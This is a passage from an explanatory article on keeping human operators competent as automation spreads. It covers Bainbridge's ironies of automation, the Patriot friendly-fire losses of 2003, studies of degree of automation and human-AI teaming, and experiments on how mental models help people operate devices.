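# Training Versus Aiding: Keeping Operators Competent When Automation Does Most of the Work

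## Why automated systems still need competent people

Machines now handle most of the routine work of flying an airliner or running a refinery, and a growing part of reading medical scans and writing software. In many of these jobs, a person still watches the machine and takes over when it fails. That person gets little practice at the work but has to do it at short notice. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have written about this problem since around 1980. Designers can address it in two broad ways, by training people beforehand or by helping them while they work.

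### Operators, training and aiding

An operator is anyone responsible for a task that a machine mostly performs. Pilots and plant controllers are the classic examples, but the term also covers drivers whose cars maintain their own speed and following distance, and programmers who get most of their code from an AI system.

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automatic system and steps in when it fails. A shop assistant does this when looking after a row of self-service tills and walking over when one rejects a bag of apples. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* describes silent, shaded control rooms in the process industries, where workers sit alone or in small teams before screens of pipes, valves and numbers. Soldiers have moved into this role too. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report on air defence command systems deals mainly with how growing automation changes the operator's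 job and the training problems that follow.

Training means managing people's experience so that they gain knowledge and skill before they need it, as in driving lessons. It can teach system knowledge, which is how the system works, such as why brakes overheat on a long descent. It can also teach operational knowledge, which is how to operate the system to get a task done, such as when to change down a gear.

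Aiding means giving help during the task, as a satellite navigation device does by showing the next turn. Aids can be very simple. *Job performance aids* lists five basic types (procedural guide, worksheet, checklist, decision table and flowchart), all of which specify what to do and when, and leave the user less to remember. An AI system that recommends a diagnosis or an evasive manoeuvre is also an aid.

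Rouse, in *The Economics of Human Systems Integration*, distinguishes work technologies, which augment performance directly, from education and training, which enhance people's potential to perform. Training costs recur for as long as the system runs, because an organisation has to train each new recruit and refresh everyone else's skills. Aiding is mainly a capital cost, spent on developing and installing the aid, though the aid also needs upkeep. Trained people can adapt when the job changes, whereas an aid covers the situations its designers built it for. It is therefore useful to know an operator's unaided performance, meaning how well the person does the task with the automation or aid switched off.

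### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) became the standard account of why operators of automated systems need so much preparation. It deals mostly with process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks may not add up to a sensible job, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. Designers' own errors also stay in the system, and Bainbridge regarded them as a major source of operating problems. She had few figures on this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to call someone more experienced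 or take over.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators changing a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators made the change smoothly with few control actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. The two groups differ in how well they judge how strongly and when to act, and this judgment is the first thing to suffer from disuse. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a novice. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a misjudged correction a few seconds earlier.

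Diagnostic skill also weakens without use. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators would therefore retain little from classroom theory without practical exercises. Deskilling is the usual word for losing a skill through lack of use. Bainbridge also saw a problem for the next generation. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators who still drew on their old skills, but later recruits would have no such skills. Never-skilling is the more recent name for this second problem, in which people fail to acquire a skill because the machine did the task during their learning years. Pilots still complain of lost skills, as Captain Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, did in The New Indian Express' *'Automation is eroding pilots'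 manual flying skills'* (2026), but only measurement can show how large the loss is or how quickly it sets in.

Even monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge pointed to vigilance experiments, in particular Mackworth's of 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

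Monitoring has a second difficulty, which better attention would not remove. A computer that controls a process considers more variables than a person can, and does so faster, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designer brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has a poor basis even for that assessment. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they were controlling a system by hand than when they were monitoring an automated one.

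When an operator has to take over, something is wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but Bainbridge's reasoning predicts less skill and a heavier workload. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person who has to act within seconds cannot do this. Automatic control can make matters worse by hiding a growing fault, because it corrects for the drift until it can correct no further.

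*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM that applies Bainbridge's ideas to generative AI, describes the case of China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985. After an engine failed on the Boeing 747, the crew's reliance on the autopilot contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet out of control.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of experience controlling and thinking about the process during normal work when alarms are frequent, but almost none when the automation rarely needs help. Their employer then has to provide that experience in some other way. Bainbridge presents the need for greater investment only as a possibility, and gives no figures for how often takeovers fail or what the training would cost. The psychology behind her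 earlier steps rests on experiments, but the conclusion about investment is an inference from them.

Later writers have mostly extended the argument. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by late 2016, and judged that the problems it described remained unsolved despite decades of research and accident investigations. Pilots were still hearing the warning in October 2026, when Alex Fiorini told a business aviation safety meeting that crews must recognize when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026). The article in Communications of the ACM applies the argument to office work, where people now review documents and programs produced by AI systems instead of writing them. Its case for office work is an analogy with aircraft and cars, where its evidence is strongest. For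 example, drivers using adaptive cruise control can be slower to respond to hazards.

### The arithmetic of rare failure

Rare failures look very different to an individual operator than to an employer. The hypothetical figures below illustrate this.

Suppose the automation fails once in 10,000 operations and an operator oversees 1,100 operations a year. The operator can expect a failure about once every nine years (1,100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.11 a year). A workforce of 2,000 such operators can expect 220 failures a year, or about four a week.

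If failures occur independently, an operator has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a given year without meeting one, and about a 58 per cent chance of getting through the first five years. More than half of the staff with five years' service would therefore never have dealt with a real failure, even though the organisation deals with several every week. If the failures come in ten equally common kinds, each operator meets any particular kind about once in 91 years, so no one will learn to handle all ten from experience on the job.

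Suppose engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, so that it fails once in 100,000 operations. The workforce would then see 22 failures a year. Each operator could expect one about every 91 years, and roughly two out of three would complete a 40-year career without seeing any. This illustrates Bainbridge's last step, because operators' practice in handling failures falls by the same factor as the failure rate.

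A more reliable machine can still be safer even if its operators lose skill. If operators mishandled 5 per cent of the original 220 failures a year, there would be 11 bad outcomes. With only 22 failures, they would have to mishandle more than half to exceed that total. Loss of skill can cancel part of the gain from reliability, and in an extreme case all of it. Usually the stronger reason for keeping people competent is that each remaining failure may have very serious consequences.

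### When the argument applies

Bainbridge's argument assumes that the automation is imperfect and that a person is the fallback. Strauch treats the first assumption as a basic truth about any system in which people and technology work together. People design and manage even the most automated systems, so human error can still enter them, and complex designs contain flaws that nobody foresaw.

Designers can sometimes avoid relying on an operator to step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping the process is simple and cheap, because then nobody needs the skill to rescue it. She also thought that some failures move too fast for people. In a pressurised water nuclear reactor, a fault can develop within a few seconds, so the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are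 unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant. An aircraft in flight is different because it cannot simply stop and its crew often has some time to act.

The article in Communications of the ACM acknowledges that human oversight does not improve results in every situation, and that machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. Maintaining operators' skills adds little safety when people also err on the cases the machine gets wrong. There may be other reasons to keep a person in the job. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human component, and the article calls for a person to remain accountable for the outcome. But someone who is responsible but unable to intervene has what Bainbridge called one of the worst types of job, because it is boring and very responsible. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the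 night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

### What each remedy does to the other

Training replaces the practice that automation has taken away. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, giving them time on a simulator. A simulator can present faults unfamiliar to the trainee, but only those that someone has anticipated, so she wanted training to concentrate on general problem-solving strategies.

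Aiding reduces how much the operator has to notice, remember or do during a failure. Alarms direct attention to the right part of the plant, displays show target values next to actual ones, and advice can cover likely causes and possible actions. Sometimes the best help is to take other work away. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning more deeply with the autopilot on during an aircraft emergency, presumably because it freed them from continuous control. They reported planning less with it on in abnormal weather and similar conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions.

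Mixed results like these are one reason for adaptive aiding, in which the amount or kind of help changes with the operator's state and the demands of the task. Chu and Rouse tried an early version in the 1970s. If the operator was controlling by hand, their computer took over decisions once one task was waiting, but if an autopilot was on, it did so only once three were waiting.

Designers can combine training and aiding in one system. *Intelligent tutoring and aiding in satellite ground control* proposes a system that aids operators while they work and tutors them away from the live task. The tutor is an intelligent tutoring system, which is software that teaches a skill by tracking what the learner knows and adapting practice and feedback to it. The prototype, GT-VITA, included only the tutor.

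Combining training and aiding takes care, because each can undermine the other. According to Bainbridge, people who follow advice respond more slowly than people who can work out the actions for themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. She speculated that very good displays might also limit learning. People remember information better when they have had to work on its meaning, so an operator who can read the state of the plant at a glance may learn less about how the plant works. If so, the gap in knowledge would stay hidden until an emergency disabled the display.

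An operator's skill can also turn an aid into a hindrance. An operator who can make the decision alone may keep doing so, and then has to check the computer's answer as well. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which this happened, and the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it. Managers can make matters worse by cutting training because operators have an aid, or by tolerating a poor display because operators have been trained. How much to rely on training and how much on aids depends on the task, especially on what the operator must still be able to do when the automation and the aid fail together.

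## Deciding what people must still be able to do

An organisation needs people who can respond when automation fails, but keeping up every skill they once used would spend much of its training budget on work they will never have to do again. It is easier to decide which skills to keep by considering one function at a time, because one machine often performs several functions that fail in quite different ways. A function here is a single job the automation does, such as keeping a tank at the right level.

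### Five questions about each function

The first step is to describe the job as people do it now. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this a job and task analysis, and warn against simply updating the task list of an older, less automated system. They cite a 2003 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, that the Army rarely did this analysis properly and that its training suffered for the life of most systems.

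For each function, the analyst then asks:

1. How can it fail? It may stop, carry on with a wrong reading, or work exactly as designed in a situation the designers did not foresee. No list is complete, so it needs an entry for failures nobody has thought of.
2. Will the failure be visible? Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Gradual decline under strain is an advantage in people, but a machine that gets slowly worse gives its operator little to notice.
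3. How long does the operator have between the first noticeable sign and the damage?
4. Can the process stop safely, and what does stopping cost?
5. What does a missed failure cost, and how often would one happen?

These questions condense Bainbridge's longer list, which also includes the size of the process, how much the product varies and the operator's qualities.

The answers show what role a person needs to have, though some functions need no human role. Monitoring means noticing that the function has failed, then stopping it or calling for help. Diagnosis means working out why it failed, which matters when different causes need different remedies. Takeover means doing the machine's work by hand until it recovers. Takeover often requires diagnosis too, but not if the same action works whatever the cause. The table applies the questions to an invented water-treatment works.

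| Function | How it fails, and whether this shows | Time to respond | Safe stop? | Cost of a missed failure | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to a pump after a short circuit | The breaker sticks, with no earlier sign | Under a second | Yes | Fire | None; a second breaker acts automatically |
| Dosing the water with chlorine | The sensor drifts and the dose falls, but the display looks normal | Hours | Yes, while stored water lasts | Illness across the town | Monitoring and diagnosis |
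| Holding pressure in the mains | The controller freezes and an alarm sounds | Several minutes | No | Loss of supply, possible contamination | Takeover |
| Choosing when to clean the filters | It cleans too often, which shows in monthly records | Weeks | Yes | Slightly higher bills | None |

An operator watching the screen would not notice the falling chlorine dose, because the screen shows the faulty sensor's reading. They have to be able to test a water sample by hand and trust the result over the display.

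The last step is to turn each role into something an assessor can check. Hawley and colleagues define a competency as a set of skills performed to a specific standard under specific conditions. For the chlorine function, the requirement might be that an operator working alone at night can detect within an hour that the dose has fallen to 20 per cent below target. Some requirements have to cover the whole job. Hawley and colleagues warn that an air defence trainee could meet the standard for every separate task and still have no idea how to fight an air battle.

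### Bainbridge's rule on time

How quickly a failure develops limits what an operator can do about it. If the damage comes within a few seconds, as in Bainbridge's reactor example, the response has to be automatic. Even an operator following the process closely would have had no earlier warning signs. If the process can safely run for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

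Between these extremes, operators can gain time by using overlearned responses, actions they have practised so often that they no longer need to think them through. Emergency braking is an everyday example. According to Bainbridge, this requires frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the practice covers every category. If a failure calls for more actions than a person can perform in the time available, she would automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator.

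Bainbridge did not define exact boundaries between the groups. An analyst applying her rule should measure the available time from when the operator can first notice the fault, which may be long after it began. Suppose a fault causes damage after ten minutes but sets off an alarm only after eight. The operator has two minutes to respond, so someone who needs five to understand the state of the plant cannot reason the problem out in time. An earlier alarm might solve this and cost less than years of drills.

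### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White.

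Main and Williams were returning to Kuwait in a Royal Air Force Tornado on the night of 22 March. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

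Training was only one of several contributing factors. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for one identification mode that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault the aircrew did not know about.

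A Patriot interceptor shot down White's F/A-18 early in April, after commanders had added a safeguard. The account in *Patriot Wars* is by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the losses. Units had put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries under that headquarters were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker detected the F/A-18 instead.

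The two cases called for different abilities. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed to question the computer's classification within a minute. Under Bainbridge's rule, that is long enough for a practised response but hardly long enough to reason through a new problem, and the response they had practised was to fire. The tactical director needed to know which mode the batteries were in and what a ready launcher would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

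### Routine and adaptive expertise

The Army's board of inquiry called for a fresh look at how much expertise Patriot operators need. It considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard", and criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". An earlier Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), also listed "atrophied" air defence skills among the problems.

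Hawley and colleagues build on the board's criticism by distinguishing two kinds of expertise. Crews need routine expertise when equipment and events behave as expected, and drills can build much of it. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise an unusual situation and solve the problem, including when the automation is wrong. It depends on routine expertise, because people have to know normal operation well before they can recognise a departure from it.

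An analyst's list of competences therefore needs separate entries for "can carry out the engagement procedure" and "can tell when the system has misclassified an aircraft", because practice at one does not guarantee the other. Hawley and colleagues also warn against simply adding the surprises of 2003 to the drills. Those events were examples of a much larger class, and later ones will differ. The Defense Science Board likewise wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been told about.

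Adaptive expertise takes a long time to build. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues estimated that a US officer with no Patriot training could qualify for a control post in about eight months. The Israeli equivalent took at least 31 months, including time in a unit, and US air traffic controllers took 28 to 40 months. Hawley and colleagues compared preparation times, not results, and did not claim that either longer programme was the right length. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews now learned to question the system's classifications, but that the Army had not made training much longer. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as expected.

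The evidence does not show that better-trained crews would have prevented the losses. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, focuses on decisions about software. It blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed Patriot, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. Both explanations can be partly right. Tighter classification criteria might have saved the Tornado whatever the crew's skill, and would also have protected every other aircraft. An analyst who finds a failure that only an exceptional operator would catch should therefore ask whether engineers can remove it.

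### More automation and harder failures

Designers also affect what people must be able to do by choosing how much of a task to automate. Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out. Researchers call the overall amount the degree of automation, and it rises as the machine takes on later steps or does more within each step. In a hospital, an alarm for an abnormal heartbeat has a low degree of automation, and a system that also selects the treatment has a higher one.

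The main evidence on how more automation affects performance during failures is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 18 experiments. In it, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. They explain this pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with the analogy that taller trees fall harder.

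The analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently two things rise or fall together. The correlation between degree of automation and routine performance was +0.51. In the nine experiments that measured performance after people had to return to manual work, it was −0.34. The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, although only six experiments compared designs before and after that step. Rank correlations also do not measure how much worse people performed. Still, analysts can treat that step as a warning sign, because once a machine starts choosing the action, operators may stop working out the choice for themselves. The ability to choose unaided therefore deserves its own entry on the list.

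Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) instead tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not harm the crews' handling of failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve failed while the computerised procedures supporting the crew kept working, so they were not surprised that more support did no harm. They added that the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the crews' own ratings fitted the original pattern. However, they accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and called the question open. An employer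 with a simulator can test its own crews by simulating failures of both the automation and the equipment it controls.

### When human intervention does not help

Some skills are not worth keeping. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, argues that machines can, and arguably should, take over many tasks that rely on practised physical responses, such as holding an aircraft on its heading and altitude. People tire, lose concentration and take about half a second to react. Cummings limits this argument to cases where uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. People have more to contribute as uncertainty rises, because they can draw on experience of varied situations. On this view, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more expert than one who has flown the same hours without any.

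Air defence also has functions that people should leave to the machine. Hawley criticises how the Army used automatic mode, but he thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of action. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's missile defence in that war as a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews.

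A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on whether people and AI do better together than alone. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in decision tasks, that combinations did better at creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Combinations also tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate today's AI systems and that many used simple classifiers.

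Newer evidence is consistent with this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this finding was exploratory and does not establish cause. The studies varied widely, and their averages are a poor guide to rare failures. A person who slightly worsens results on ordinary cases could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

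Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined whether people catch a machine's errors. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online answered questions on subjects from general knowledge to detecting deception. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9 per cent for the model alone to 69.3 per cent.

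The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model alone. They gained mostly by accepting correct suggestions, and their improvement where the model was wrong was not statistically significant. The participants were not trained operators, so a skilled crew might do better. But the result shows that higher accuracy with an aid does not prove that people can catch its mistakes.

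An operator who intervenes can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them (2 per cent) wrong. The operator corrects 40 per cent of these errors, or 80, but also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 new errors. Together they make 218 errors, 18 more than the machine alone.

In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, the operator catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions, then intervention reduces the number of errors only when

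*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the operator catches 40 per cent of its errors, wrongful overrides must stay below about 0.8 per cent of cases for the operator to correct more errors than they add. If the machine improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the limit falls to about 0.04 per cent. The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If each missed failure in the first example did twice as much harm as a wrongful override, the operator's 80 corrections would outweigh the 98 new errors.

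### What would justify dropping a requirement

An employer can reasonably stop requiring a competence if it has good evidence for one of the following:

- **The process can stop safely.** Engineers have tested the shutdown with realistic faults, it works even when the main automation has failed, and the organisation can afford the interruption.
- **No person could respond in time.** The failure develops too fast even for a practised response, and a reliable automatic one is in place.
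- **People do not improve the outcome.** Trials have compared the machine alone with the machine and a trained operator, included the serious failures as well as ordinary cases, and weighed missed failures against wrongful overrides.

The third kind of evidence is the hardest to get, because serious failures are rare and trials have to create them artificially. An average over routine work is not enough. A poor result from operators with little practice is not enough either, since it may only show that the employer has neglected their training.

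Before dropping the requirement, the analyst should check whether another competence depends on it. Operators who adjust a chlorine dose by hand learn how the water responds, and they may need that knowledge to diagnose a faulty sensor. The employer also has to check whether the law requires the training.

A decision that was sound for one use of a machine may not be sound for another. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers the mode appropriate for Safeguard, but Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification was more likely. The Army had not thought hard enough about the difference. New software, new sensors or a new kind of work should therefore prompt a fresh analysis of the functions they affect.

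An employer that no longer requires people to keep a skill should also stop relying on them to use it. US policy requires "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley found that developers and users often thought little more than having someone at the console met this requirement. He argues that such a system is in practice fully automatic if its crew is inadequately trained. Its safety case, the document explaining why it is safe enough to use, should then not count the person watching as a safeguard.

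## Teaching how a system works and how to operate it

Once an employer has listed what its operators must be able to do, the hardest choice in deciding what to teach them is usually how much theory to include. Shepherd (1992) reports that process plants have long treated basic knowledge of the plant, with some elementary physics and chemistry, as an essential part of operator training. This knowledge helps trainees learn the names of the equipment and see the reasons for some procedures, and it can motivate them, but Shepherd warns that trainers may overdo it. Experiments from the 1980s give some guidance on which theory is worth teaching.

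### Two kinds of knowledge in one boiler

A home heating boiler shows the difference between system knowledge and operational knowledge. Many boilers pump water round a sealed loop of pipes and radiators, and a gauge on the front shows the pressure in the loop. If the pressure drops too low, the householder opens a filling valve until it rises, closes the valve and restarts the boiler. Knowing these steps is operational knowledge. A householder can learn them in a minute and get the heating back on without knowing why they work.

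Knowing how the system works includes knowing that the loop is sealed, so a fall in pressure usually means that water or air has escaped. A householder who knows this will not worry if the pressure drops after letting trapped air out of a radiator, but will look for a leak if it drops every week for no apparent reason. Someone who knows only the procedure will keep adding water, which restores the pressure each time while the leak gets worse. However, even a householder who understands the loop cannot get the heating back without being able to find the filling valve.

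### The phaser bank experiments

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it. They built a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and a computer simulated the device behind it. Participants tried to make one of the lights flash.

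Half of the 40 participants, the model group, began with a diagram and a description based on the television series *Star Trek*. They read that the panel fired the "phaser bank", a weapon on the starship Enterprise. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and on to two accumulators, which stored it. The knob selected which accumulator would supply the phaser bank, and each accumulator had its own firing button. An indicator light came on only if its component was working and receiving power, and the secondary accumulator had no light. The description did not explain how any component worked inside. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing.

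The other 20 participants, the rote group, learned none of this. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, which used abbreviations for the controls. Two procedures covered normal operation, one for each accumulator. For the main accumulator, participants turned on the power, set the knob to that accumulator, pressed its button, waited for the flashing to finish, returned the knob to neutral and switched off. The other eight procedures covered malfunctions. In some, switching to the other accumulator would still make the light flash. In the rest, nothing would work, so participants had to report an error and shut the device down. Participants moved on to the next procedure after three correct attempts in a row.

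Kieras and Bovair tested everyone immediately after training, then told them to look for shortcuts and tested them again right away. The 37 participants who returned about a week later took the test a third time.

| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
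| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

Kieras and Bovair put the model group's typical advantage at 20 per cent, which mainly reflects how fast people carried out the procedures. The difference in shortcuts is more striking. The experimenters had deliberately made four of the malfunction procedures inefficient. For instance, if the booster had failed, its light stayed off when the power came on, so people who knew what the light meant could skip selecting an accumulator and pressing the button.

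The model reliably reduced training time for only three of the ten procedures. These were the first procedure and the two that introduced the idea of switching accumulators when one failed. The rote group took an average of 380 seconds to learn one of the switching procedures, compared with 137 seconds for the model group.

Participants spent an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) learning the model and then saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their training took about six minutes longer in total. At the same average saving, a course would need about 15 procedures for the time saved to equal the time spent on the model. An employer would have to justify the extra six minutes by the better performance afterwards.

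The model did not help when the phaser bank itself had failed. The main accumulator's light stayed on, so trying the other accumulator was pointless, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. After a week, only 21 per cent of the rote group's responses to this fault and 11 per cent of the model group's were correct. The model group was also more likely to decide mistakenly, without pressing the firing button, that the device could not work. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing the model could make some aspects of performance worse.

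Their second experiment tested why the model helped. Ten new participants, five in each group, had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Most of the rote group found the secondary accumulator's procedure first, after an average of 26 actions, when the minimum was five. The model group began with the main accumulator and needed an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was seven. On the first run through the malfunctions, the rote group averaged 23.1 actions per fault and the model group averaged 9.2.

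The two groups also gave different reasons for what they did. Members of the model group talked about where the power was going. One of them pressed a firing button before turning on the power to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. Members of the rote group tried controls from left to right or worked through the combinations. Some thought the device was behaving randomly or suspected the experimenters of changing the rules.

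By its last run, the rote group was as efficient as the model group. The model therefore mainly saved effort on a panel that was safe to experiment with. An operator who has just taken over a refinery cannot try 20 wrong actions to find out what works, so getting it nearly right the first time matters much more there.

### Which facts about a device help

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets the user infer what to do. The knowledge can be superficial and incomplete. Their participants could use the diagram without knowing what an accumulator was made of, because the diagram showed which control sent power where.

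A third experiment, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984), tested this more directly by separating the facts about connections from the rest of the original description. Thirty people took part in four groups. Two groups learned how the controls, lights and components were connected, one with the Star Trek story and one with neutral names such as "buffer" and "pulser". A third group learned the story and its invented physics, including matter and antimatter, dilithium crystals and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. The fourth group learned nothing about how the system worked.

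People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, whether or not they had also learned the invented physics. Those who did not know the connections needed 21.0. Among them, people who had learned the physics averaged 17.7 and those given no explanation averaged 24.3, but the physics made no statistically significant difference. It was coherent and participants had passed a test on it, but they could not use it to tell which button to press.

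In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, a final report on the project, Kieras (1985) used the findings to set two conditions for teaching how something works. The knowledge must be specific enough for the user to infer the exact procedure, and the user must gain something by inferring it instead of memorising it. The telephone fails the second condition because its few procedures are easy to memorise without understanding the exchange. Many word-processor commands fail the first. For example, a programmer chose the keystrokes for closing a document arbitrarily, so a user could not infer them from an explanation of computing.

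Kieras applied the same reasoning to electronics. A technician repairing a complex system usually traces the power or signal through a set of modules to find the faulty one, then replaces it. This can take subtle reasoning about how the modules connect, but it seldom requires Ohm's law. Basic theory becomes important when the technician has to find a faulty component inside a module.

The value of system knowledge also depends on how varied the work is. For someone who will operate one machine under stress, Kieras recommends drilling the specific procedures until they are automatic. For a maintenance worker who will encounter many kinds of equipment, he thinks it is better to teach the general conditions that equipment must satisfy to work. In another of his studies, electronics experts could often operate unfamiliar devices without instructions, but their confidence sometimes led to mistakes.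 Many plugged a lamp into the wrong socket on an unfamiliar medical stimulator and then spent a long time trying to make it work.

### The PLANT experiment

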